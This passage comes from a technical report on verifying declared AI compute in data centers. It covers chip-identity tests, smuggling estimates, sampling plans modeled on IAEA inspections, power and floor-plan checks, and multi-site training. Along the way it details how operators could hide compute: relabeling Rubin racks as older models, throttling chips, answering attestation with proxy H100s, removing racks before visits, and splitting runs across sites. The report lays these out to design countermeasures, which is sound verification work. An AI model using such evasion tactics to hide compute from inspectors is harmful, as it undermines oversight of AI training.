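The table applies this to the hall's 16,000 declared H100s. The percentages compare the hidden rate with the hall's declared total. In the last column, each chip uses its fastest training format, so the declared total is 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s instead of the 1.6 × 10^20 in FP8.

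| Real chip, labeled "H100" | Hidden FP8 rate per chip (10^15 FLOP/s) | 1,600 relabeled, FP8 | All 16,000 relabeled, FP8 | All 16,000 relabeled, fastest formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B200, eight-GPU server | 2.5 | +2.6% | +26% | +40% |
| B300, eight-GPU server | 2.5 | +2.6% | +26% | +65% |
| Rubin, eight-GPU server | 15.5 | +16% | +157% | +186% |

Disguising a few B200s gains the operator little, because adding 1% to the hall's FP8 rate would take 78 servers full of them. If all 16,000 H100s were really B200s, the compute ceiling for 90 days would rise by about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is almost the size of run that Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues would ban. But the operator would have to fake the labels on 2,000 servers and explain their power draw.

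Relabeling whole racks is more dangerous. If the operator declared the 100 Rubin racks as GB200 NVL72 racks, which also hold 72 liquid-cooled GPUs each, the hall's declared FP8 rate would be 6.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is below Aguirre's limit of 10^20 and less than half the real rate of 1.6 × 10^20. At full power, each rack would draw 227 kW instead of the expected 132 kW, so the operator would have to limit the GPUs' power whenever inspectors were watching the meters.

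### Testing chips without trusting their labels

The simplest test is to time the multiplication of two large matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP. For n = 8,192, that is 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP, so an H100 working in FP8 needs at least 0.56 milliseconds and a B200 at least 0.24. If a chip labeled "H100" finishes in 0.4 milliseconds, it is running at 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the label is false. The inspectors would repeat the multiplication thousands of times and average the times.

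The inspectors also need to know that the chip did the work, so they check its answer. They choose a random list of 8,192 numbers and multiply it first by the second matrix and then by the first. They then multiply the same list by the chip's answer. If the two results agree, apart from small rounding errors, the answer is almost certainly right. The check takes about 4 × 10^8 FLOP, far less than producing the answer, and a laptop can do it in a moment.

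A timed test establishes only a chip's minimum speed, because operators can slow the chip by lowering its clock speed or power limit. For example, a B200 at 44% of its normal clock speed matches an H100 in FP8. A minimum is enough to catch replicas, since an empty case can't reach the H100's rate. It isn't enough to rule out disguised chips. A result too fast for the labelled model proves that the label is false, but a faster chip that has been slowed down can produce a normal result.

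Inspectors can make throttling harder to hide by testing INT8 speed. A Rubin or a B300 is much slower than an H100 in INT8, so neither could pass as an H100 at any clock speed, but a throttled B200 would. An operator who controls the software could cheat by running the integer test on the Rubin's BF16 circuits, which are fast enough, so inspectors should start the server from their own drive.

Measuring power during the speed test also helps detect a B200 disguised as an H100. At full speed in FP8, an H100 uses about 0.35 joules per 10^12 FLOP, a B200 0.22 and a Rubin between 0.10 and 0.13. If these ratios hold at lower speeds, a B200 throttled to the H100's rate would draw about 440 W and a Rubin 200 to 260 W, compared with 700 W for a real H100. To hide the difference, the operator would have to waste the missing power on the same circuit. Actual readings will differ because chips rarely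 reach their peak rate and their efficiency changes with clock speed, so inspectors would need readings from a known H100 for comparison.

Measuring a chip's memory is another way to identify it, and the easiest way to tell an H200 from an H100. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, an H200 has 141, a B200 has about 180 and a Rubin has 288. The inspectors can fill the memory with random numbers, which the chip can't compress, and read them back. If the chip returns 120 gigabytes at the speed of its own memory, it is not an 80-gigabyte H100. This test also gives only a minimum, because modified firmware could hide part of the memory.

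Inspectors can settle most of the remaining doubts by opening the package. With the heatsink off, they can see that an H100 has a single large processor die, while a B200 or a Rubin has two side by side. No clock setting or firmware can hide the second die. But a technician has to shut down the server, remove the cooling hardware and reassemble everything afterward, at some risk of damage, so operators will accept this check only for a small sample of chips. The sample size depends on how many false labels the inspectors need to be sure of catching.

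Attestation is a quicker way to identify the model of chips that support it. A B200 can't produce a valid H100 certificate of its own, but an operator could keep real H100s in another room to respond to attestation requests sent to the disguised B200s. This would be cheap for an operator who had just replaced H100s with B200s and still owned the old chips. Inspectors can prevent it by disconnecting the server from the network. They can then reserve the timed tests and heatsink removal for chips that can't attest or whose keys they distrust.

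### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggled chips can be genuine, correctly labeled and fully working but missing from the records that inspectors use. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI estimates the number at 466,000, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Its median estimate of their computing power is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025. Eight of the example halls would have the same amount of compute.

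Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with the about 157,000 diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news reports, then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undiscovered cases. It gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives a median of about 700,000.

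The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that known cases account for between 10% and 80% of diverted compute. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, says the known schemes set a minimum for the total. Epoch AI doesn't treat the sum of known cases as a minimum, because courts haven't tested most of the allegations, but it thinks the true total is almost certainly higher.

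Marketplace listings and customs records also point to a large trade. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference of more than $3 billion, since exporters have more reason than importers to hide the trade.

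### Tracing smuggled chips through sales records

Even an honest government will leave out smuggled chips if it declares its chips from purchase records, because the recorded buyer was a company in another country. Chinese buyers then got the chips from middlemen, and Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. If the government knows about the chips and wants to hide them, the foreign purchase makes that easy.

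Inspectors can still identify these chips from the maker's sales records. Suppose they read the identifiers of the hall's 16,000 H100s, and Nvidia's records show that it sold 2,000 of them to a server maker that supplied a cloud company in Singapore. The chips may be smuggled, the cloud company may have resold them legally, or somebody may have copied the serial numbers from the company's chips. Visiting the company would help inspectors work out which happened. If servers there carry the same numbers, at least one set is false. If the company says it still has the chips but can't show them, it has probably diverted them.

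According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia cataloged servers and racks with only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or been somewhere Nvidia didn't look. Epoch AI considers their fate much less certain than that of the servers in the Supermicro case.

Nvidia's records often end with the first buyer. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data center, and each has records of part of its route. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. When senators asked Nvidia's Jensen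 Huang in December 2026 how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, he gave no number. McGuire concludes that investigators need to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out which data centers received the chips.

Inspectors count a smuggled chip on the inspected floor like any other and add its peak rate to the total, so its origin doesn't affect the estimate. Smuggling does affect the estimate when inspectors rely on declared purchases instead of their own count, or when the chips are in a building they haven't visited. In the second case, only a comparison of the number of chips sold worldwide with the number located could show that some are missing.

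### Location checks and the US rules of November 2026

Governments could notice missing chips sooner if they regularly verified each chip's location. The most promising method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers from the server. Radio signals can travel faster, so a cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to about 1,500 kilometers. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

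The reply must include an attestation to show that the signal reached the right chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says that timed checks can use the attestation features chips already have. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Timed checks can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer near Malaysia, but not which building it is in.

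Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET compared five kinds of location check: visits, mailing chips in, video calls, inventory software, and automatic location methods such as GPS and timed signals. Only visits and timed signals met all of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, visits never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The researchers still recommend visits to follow up on suspicious results. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks for exported AI chips.

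In an inspection of the example hall, these checks would mainly confirm that the declared chips haven't left the region. They wouldn't reveal undeclared chips in the hall, because an operator can keep those off any network the trusted servers can reach.

A new US export rule will produce better records of chips sold from now on. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales to qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the seller must report them. The rule also requires a license for chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Sellers and data centers must check who owns their customers,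 and companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get licenses, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule won't produce records of the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers had already moved by the end of 2025.

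## How many chips inspectors must test

Inspectors can scan the stickers on every server in the example hall within a day or two, but they can't test every chip. At ten minutes per chip, timing the 16,000 H100s would take one inspector almost 2,700 hours. The practical solution is to count everything and test a random sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a full count, using each chip's unique identifier to confirm that the right chips are present. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald suggests that auditors of exported chips first check the number of servers, then pick a few at random to inspect closely.

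### The basic rule

Suppose that a fraction d of the chips labeled "H100" are really something else. A randomly chosen chip is genuine with probability 1 − d, so n random tests all miss the false ones with probability (1 − d)^n. To find at least one false chip with probability p, the team needs:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − d)

For p = 95% and d = 5%, this gives 58.4, so the team has to test 59 chips. For d = 1%, it has to test 299. The rule is standard in quality control. US food inspectors use it to plan how many samples to take, according to FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), and Quality Magazine recommends the same numbers of defect-free samples for medical devices, 59 for medium risk and 299 for high risk.

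If all 59 tests are clean, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the labels are false. This means that if 5% or more were false, at most one such inspection in 20 would miss them. The 95% is not the probability that the operator is honest, which also depends on how likely the operator was to cheat in the first place. Even 299 tests would usually miss a very small fraud. If only 16 of the 16,000 chips had false labels, the tests would find one 26% of the time.

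The size of the hall hardly matters, and 59 tests would be enough for 160,000 chips too. For small groups the rule asks for too many tests, because the team never tests the same item twice. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) gives the formula that nuclear inspectors use instead:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D the number of false ones, and β the acceptable probability of missing them all. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five false racks among 100, inspectors need to test 46 racks under this formula, compared with 59 under the basic rule. The IAEA's formula is an approximation, but Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that it never overestimates the number of tests needed by more than three in cases relevant to nuclear inspections.

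### How much computing power could remain hidden

If 5% of the hall's H100s were really Rubins, each of those 800 chips would add 15.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s of unrecorded FP8 compute. The hall's total would rise by 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 8%. If they were B200s, it would rise by only 1.3%. After 59 clean tests, the inspectors can therefore add 8% to their FP8 ceiling and stop testing. Another 240 clean tests would reduce the margin to 1.6%, but the choice between FP8 and NVFP4 changes the ceiling by 80%, so their time is better spent elsewhere.

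The team doesn't need to test the speed of the declared Rubins for this purpose. No chip in the earlier table of peak rates is faster, so a false "Rubin" label could only hide a slower chip. The team would still test some of them to check for non-working replicas.

An 8% margin is too wide if the declared total is just below a limit. Suppose a smaller hall has 4,800 H100s in 150 racks. Its FP8 rate is 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, just under the limit of 10^19 that Miotti and colleagues propose. Replacing one rack with a Vera Rubin NVL72 would raise the hall's rate to 1.07 × 10^19. To find that rack with 95% probability, the inspectors would have to test 143 of the 150 racks, while a sample of 59 would find it only 39% of the time. They would do better to check every rack by reading its power meter or looking inside.

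### Sampling by rack

Operators install chips in servers and racks, so false chips will probably be next to each other. The basic rule still holds if the team draws each chip at random from the whole hall, but inspectors will be tempted to save time by testing every chip in the few servers they open. Suppose 25 of the hall's 500 H100 racks are full of Rubins. If the team tests all eight chips in each of eight randomly chosen servers, it has a 34% chance of finding a Rubin. If it tests the same number of chips in two complete racks, the chance falls to 10%. The eight chips in a server normally share a board made for one model, so the team learns much more by testing one chip in each of 59 servers.

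The team also has to consider how much an operator could hide by falsifying each item. The IAEA starts with the amount of nuclear material that would matter if it went missing. It divides that by the average amount per item to get D, the smallest number of items an operator would have to falsify to hide that much. Chip inspectors can do the same with FLOP/s. The table shows how many items they would have to test for a 95% chance of detecting 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s of hidden FP8 capacity, a tenth of the example hall's total.

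| What replaces the declared H100s | Items in the hall | Hidden FP8 rate per item (10^17 FLOP/s) | False items needed | Items to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin servers with eight GPUs | 2,000 servers | 1.2 | 127 | 47 |
| Racks with four Rubin servers | 500 racks | 5.0 | 32 | 45 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 racks | 500 racks | 12 | 14 | 97 |

The sample must be twice as large for the NVL72 racks because the operator needs so few of them. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem because the IAEA formula assumes that every item contains the same amount of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when amounts vary and the operator empties as few items as possible.

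One solution is to test racks more often if they could hide more. The team gives each rack a weight equal to the most FLOP/s it could hide, given its cooling and power supply, and draws racks with probability proportional to weight. If W is the sum of all the weights and M the amount actually hidden, the false racks have a combined weight of at least M, so the probability of missing them all is at most:

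(1 − M ÷ W)^n

Suppose that 50 of the 500 H100 racks have liquid-cooling pipes and could hold an NVL72, while the other 450 could hold at most four B200 servers each. Then W is 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and 17 draws are enough to detect the same 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, compared with 97 if every rack has an equal chance of being drawn. About 60% of the draws would land on the 50 racks with pipes. The team would test one chip in every server of each rack it draws.

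Inspectors can also weight their sampling between sites by visiting larger ones more often. Grunewald estimates that, with this weighting, about 70 inspections a month per million exported chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the price of the chips.

### Keeping the sample honest

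These calculations assume that the inspectors choose the sample. If the operator can declare 5% of the racks "under maintenance", it can put all its false chips there, and tests elsewhere will not find them. A fixed pattern such as every fifth rack is also risky, because an operator who guesses it can put the false chips in the racks it skips. After arriving, the inspectors should pick positions at random from a complete list and count any refusal to allow a test as a failed test.

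The operator must also be unable to swap chips after inspectors select the sample and before they test it. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to make sure inspectors don't count the same item twice and to "freeze" material they haven't measured yet. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but doesn't prevent it. Chip inspectors could seal the doors of all 500 H100 racks before announcing which ones they will test. If the seals are intact at the next visit, inspectors can skip some retesting.

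Operators might also borrow chips from another building for an inspection. Nuclear inspectors guard against this by visiting several facilities at the same time or arriving at short notice on random dates. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but it can make some routine visits unannounced. A day may be enough to replace several servers, so chip inspections would need unannounced visits too.

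*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips, identified by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours. It cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, and argues that return requests would add little to the work of replacing them. At that rate, the hall's operator would replace about 72 H100s a year. Sending in a single sample of 59 would nearly double the number of chips removed that year, but the total would still be small for a hall of this size.

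The basic rule assumes that a test always recognizes a false chip. The IAEA distinguishes the probability of selecting a false item from the probability of recognizing it. If a test recognizes a false chip with probability q, the team has to replace d with d × q in the formula. If a timed test catches only half of the disguised chips, for example, the team has to test 119 chips instead of 59. If the operator throttles its chips in a way the test never catches, testing all 16,000 won't help. The IAEA therefore often uses a nested plan, with a quick method for many items and a more precise one for a few of them. Chip inspectors could time a few hundred chips and remove the heatsinks from a small random subset of them.

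Genuine chips can also fail a test. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a hall with only genuine chips would produce about three failures in 299 tests, so the team needs to repeat any failed test with a better method before accusing anyone. A confirmed false label proves that the declaration is wrong and widens the range of the estimate. After finding one false chip in 59 tests, the team can only say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 8% are false, and it would need a larger follow-up sample.

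Nuclear inspectors often accept less certainty than 95%. The IAEA's common verification levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which would take 5, 14 and 45 tests respectively if 5% of the chips were false. Even at the 20% level, inspectors would have an 89% chance of detecting a permanent fraud over ten independent visits.

### Catching a forbidden run

Shavit's 2023 paper uses random sampling to find out whether the chips took part in a forbidden training run, which even a perfect identity check can't reveal. His system takes its snapshots of model weights at random times, and inspectors need to find only one chip with a snapshot from the run. They have to inspect at least s chips in each monitoring period:

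s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − x)] × (Tₘ ÷ T), where x = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

Some of these letters have different meanings from those in the European Commission's formula:

- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- H is the run size, in FLOP, above which the rule applies.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform per day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the owner has.
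- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days.

The smallest number of chips that can perform H FLOP in T days is H ÷ (a × T). Dividing this number by C gives the probability that a randomly chosen chip took part, and the last factor in x is the probability that this chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. So x takes the place of d in the basic rule. Multiplying by Tₘ ÷ T spreads the inspections over the periods the run lasts.

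Shavit calculates the number of inspections needed for a 90% chance of detection, assuming H100s running at 10^15 FLOP/s, a 30-day period and one snapshot every ten days on average. He also assumes 100% utilization, because a run that uses its chips fully needs the fewest of them and is the hardest to catch.

| Run size (FLOP) | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
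|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | – | 58 |

The published figures match a common approximation, ln(1 − x) ≈ −x, which overestimates the number of inspections needed. For 100,000 chips, the exact formula gives about 758 instead of 771 and 45 instead of 60. With the approximation, T cancels out, and the number of inspections depends mainly on the size of the run relative to the owner's total computing power. An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors get more chances to sample each one. Shavit finds that making a run up to 100 times longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%.

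A snapshot is evidence of a violation only if the chip saved it after the run had used more than H FLOP, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H FLOP. To catch runs as small as 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to set H to 5 × 10^24 and do about twice as many inspections.

In the example hall, 2,200 Rubins could perform 10^26 FLOP in 30 days at their FP8 peak. Under Shavit's other assumptions, inspectors would need to check 25 chips a month if all 23,200 were equally likely to be selected. If each chip's chance of selection were proportional to its speed, nine a month would be enough.

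The formula works only if C includes all the chips that could have contributed to a training run. Several owners could each lend a small share of their chips to a joint run, so Shavit suggests that international inspectors treat all the world's chips as one stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

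No chip is publicly known to keep the logs that this system needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes activity logs among the ways states could eventually verify an agreement, but describes unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and says that insecure chips may need replacing. The H100 has counters that track FLOP, memory accesses and power consumption. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they would be weak evidence against an operator who wants to cheat. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years.

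## Chips outside the inspected floor

Random tests can establish what is on the inspected floor, but an operator may have chips elsewhere. Chips in an undeclared room on the same site, or chips removed before the inspectors arrived, make the estimate of the facility's own compute too low. The operator may also have used chips at another data center for the same training run. The facility's total is then correct, but the operator can train a larger model than it implies. Baker and colleagues therefore treat ruling out hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips as a separate goal from accounting for known data centers.

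### Undeclared rooms on the same site

Chips in a hidden room still need power, and the site can only deliver so much of it. This gives the inspectors an upper bound:

hidden rate ≤ unexplained power × highest FLOP/s per watt of any available chip

Unexplained power is what the site's supply can deliver minus what the known equipment and its cooling use. Suppose the example facility's substation can deliver 69 MW and the inspectors can account for 59 MW. The most efficient use of the other 10 MW is Nvidia's Rubin design, which provides 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt in FP8. A hidden room could therefore add at most 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s to the declared 1.6 × 10^20. The table compares this with less efficient uses of the same power. All rows except the first assume a PUE of 1.2 and chips that can draw their maximum power.

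| Hidden chips on 10 MW | Number | FP8 rate (10^19 FLOP/s) | Increase in the site's FP8 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, Nvidia's configuration | 4,000 | 7.0 | 44% |
| Rubin at full power | 2,300 | 4.1 | 26% |
| B200 in GB200 racks | 4,000 | 2.0 | 13% |
| H100 | 5,700 | 1.1 | 7% |

The inspectors have to use the first row, because they don't know what is in a room they haven't found. With each chip running in its fastest format, the 90-day ceiling rises from 2.2 × 10^27 to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the site could reach 10^27 FLOP in as little as 27 days instead of 41.

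This calculation would be worthless if the PUE were assumed rather than measured. For the declared chips, the difference between a PUE of 1.2 and one of 1.4 is about 10 MW, so either a hidden room or inefficient cooling could account for the whole gap. The inspectors should therefore meter the cooling equipment while the declared chips run at full load.

The bound on chips outside the inspected floor also assumes that the declared chips keep using their share of the power. If the operator switched off the 16,000 H100s, it would free about 28 MW, enough to run Rubins with six times the H100s' combined FP8 rate. A power reading on the day of the visit can't rule out a shutdown at other times, so the inspectors need meter records from each rack for the whole period. Without them, the only safe bound is the one for the entire 69 MW supply, which is 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about three times the declared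 rate.

Cooling sets a second limit. If the site's spare chillers can remove only 4 MW of heat, hidden equipment can't run at 10 MW for long, even if the substation can supply that much power. The inspectors calculate both limits and use the lower one.

A 10 MW gap is a margin of error rather than evidence of a hidden room, since operators routinely build spare capacity. Inspectors can reduce the margin by following every cable from the substation to its end and sealing the breakers on unused circuits. Each megawatt they explain or seal off reduces the margin by 4.4% of the declared FP8 rate. They also have to count on-site generators. Epoch AI finds that some data centers get their main power from their own gas turbines, which a utility's records would miss.

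### Comparing the building with its plans

The IAEA looks for undeclared rooms and equipment at nuclear facilities through a procedure called design information verification. The state gives the agency each facility's design, and inspectors walk through the building to check that it matches the design. They start during construction, when pipes and foundations are still visible, and return during the facility's life to look for changes.

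For a data center, the operator would hand over floor plans and diagrams of the power, cooling and network connections. The inspectors would measure each room with a laser and check that the rooms and walls add up to the building's outside dimensions. They would also trace the pipes and cables that pass through walls. The 4,000 Rubins from the example would fill 56 racks. At roughly 2.5 square meters per rack, including aisles, they would need about 140 square meters, or half a tennis court, plus space for pumps and electrical equipment. The survey can rule out the hidden room only if it leaves no space of that size unexplained.

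Inspectors can check the operator's copy of the plans against the permit applications that companies file with local authorities. Epoch AI uses these applications in its research on data centers. Air quality permits list the backup generators and their capacity, and applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. An operator may have filed these documents years before anyone thought of inspecting the site. But plans change after filing, and many authorities don't publish the documents.

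Old satellite images are another independent record. The inspectors can use free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite to look for an extension or excavation missing from the plans. These images are frequent enough to date land clearing and roof completion, but too coarse to show individual cooling fans. To identify cooling equipment, Epoch AI prefers images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better.

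### Chips removed before the visit

A chip removed before an inspection can't contribute to a future run at the site unless it comes back, but it may have contributed to a past one, so even a perfect count of the remaining chips can understate the site's past compute. Suppose the example hall had another 20 Rubin racks for 60 days and the operator removed them before the visit. Their 1,440 GPUs could have performed 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8, enough to exceed California's threshold without the rest of the hall.

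The basic check is an account of every chip:

missing chips = opening stock + deliveries − documented departures − chips present

Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, where measurement errors usually leave a small remainder. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so their remainder should be zero. Some chips leave for repair, about 72 H100s a year at the failure rate mentioned earlier, but each should have a return record from the maker or server supplier.

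Purchase records may not show when a chip was first used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips, notes that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a company that assembles servers. Installation can take weeks or months more, so a purchased chip missing from the hall may still be at the assembler's factory.

Electricity records are useful because the power company keeps them and they include power used by chips that have since been removed. At full load, the 20 extra racks would have added about 6 MW at the site's main meter, including cooling and other equipment. Removing them would lower the site's consumption by almost a tenth. The drop could have a harmless cause, such as the end of a large job, so the inspectors would compare its date with rack-level records and delivery notes.

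An electricity bill also gives an upper bound on how much computation a site could have done. At 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, one gigawatt-hour can power at most 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in FP8, whatever chips used it. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs at least 4 gigawatt-hours. If the example facility drew 59 MW for 90 days, it would be billed for 127 gigawatt-hours, enough for up to 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP. This bound is loose, because the declared chips could have performed only 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8. The bound is tighter when the site has used much less electricity than its supply allows.

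Network equipment can also hold evidence of removed chips. A switch may have logs of the devices connected to it, and inspectors can count its ports and cables. In a network like the one Reflection used for Beam, each GPU has its own 400-gigabit connection, so removing 20 racks of 72 GPUs would leave 1,440 connections unused. Spare ports are common, so a mismatch between the network equipment and the chips on the floor is only a reason to ask for more records. A match is weak evidence that no chips were removed, because the operator controls the logs.

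Cameras can make visits after the first count easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors install cameras mainly to check that declared chips stay in their data centers. Inspectors would still have to use records to work out what happened before the cameras were installed.

### Training one model at several sites

In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process different data, and combine their results after every step. Doing this between two sites takes a very fast connection. The speed it needs is roughly:

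link speed = weights × bits per weight ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

A model the size of Beam, with 501 billion weights, 16 bits per weight and an assumed 10 seconds per step, would need a connection of about 800 gigabits per second. Distance is a smaller problem, since a signal to a site 1,000 kilometers away and back takes a thousandth of the step.

Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. If the sites exchange results every 100 steps and use 8 bits per weight, the required bandwidth falls to 4 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial connection can provide.

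Developers have trained models in both ways. Google trained its largest model of 2023 on chips in several data centers, using its own fast network, according to its *Gemini* report (2023). The startup Prime Intellect used a low-communication method to train a much smaller model, with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens. According to its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), up to 14 servers on three continents worked on the model at once. The run kept 83% of its computing power in use, or 96% when all the servers were in the United States. Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested a similar method on models with up to 10 billion weights and found that its results improved relative to ordinary training as the models grew.

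INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be more than 1,600 times as large, so INTELLECT-1's 17% loss is only a rough guide to what a forbidden run would lose. The inspectors assume no loss when they calculate an upper bound, so they don't need the exact figure.

With k sites, the formula for the size of a run becomes:

C = E × L × (N₁ × H₁ × U₁ + N₂ × H₂ × U₂ + … + Nₖ × Hₖ × Uₖ)

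E is the share of the sites' combined output that remains after losses from working at a distance. The other letters have the same meanings as in the European Commission's formula, with a separate chip count, peak rate and utilization for each site. For the compute ceiling, E and every U are 1, so the combined ceiling is the sum of the sites' ceilings. The table applies this formula to several copies of the example hall. The plausible runs use FP8 at 40% utilization, with a 17% loss if there is more than one site.

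| Number of equal sites | 90-day ceiling, fastest formats (10^27 FLOP) | Plausible 90-day run (10^26 FLOP) | Plausible time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 184 days |
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 111 days |
| 5 | 11 | 20 | 44 days |
| 10 | 22 | 41 | 22 days |

An inspection of one hall counts only the chips in that hall. A new run there would need at least 41 days to pass 10^27 FLOP, but if the operator has a second hall of the same size, the two together could do it in just over 20 days. The time between visits therefore has to depend on all the chips the operator could use together.

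The same problem affects limits on computing speed. Twenty sites could each stay at the 10^19 FLOP/s that Miotti and colleagues would allow and together complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 174 days, at 40% utilization and with the 17% loss. The limit would have to apply to the combined speed of everything an owner controls, or the agreement would need a separate way to detect runs split across sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that developers would train in a few large data centers if there were no restrictions, but that a ban would push violators toward highly distributed training. It gives a site with 5,000 chips as an example of what might have to be monitored for this reason.

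Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because most of its chips only generate attempts and don't have to stay synchronized with the rest. If an operator divided the work between sites in the same proportions as Reflection divided it between Beam's GPUs, a hall that only updated the weights could be supported by four to five times as many GPUs elsewhere.

To look for shared runs, inspectors can count the fibers leaving the building, read the ratings of the equipment at each end, and ask for traffic records. High capacity isn't proof of a shared run, because cloud companies also need it to copy data and serve customers. In the same report, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can send text to users but can't exchange training updates efficiently. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast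 connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside.

Sending text takes far less bandwidth than sending training updates. A million tokens of text per second takes about 32 megabits per second at four bytes per token. At that speed, sending one set of 8-bit updates for a model of Beam's size would take about 35 hours. But better low-communication training methods would make the bandwidth limit less effective, and the inspectors would have to check that nobody had added another connection.

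### How many chips could be elsewhere

The world's total stock of AI chips is an upper limit on how many an operator could have at other sites. Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million chips sold by the end of 2025 and count 15.7 million of them as traced to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

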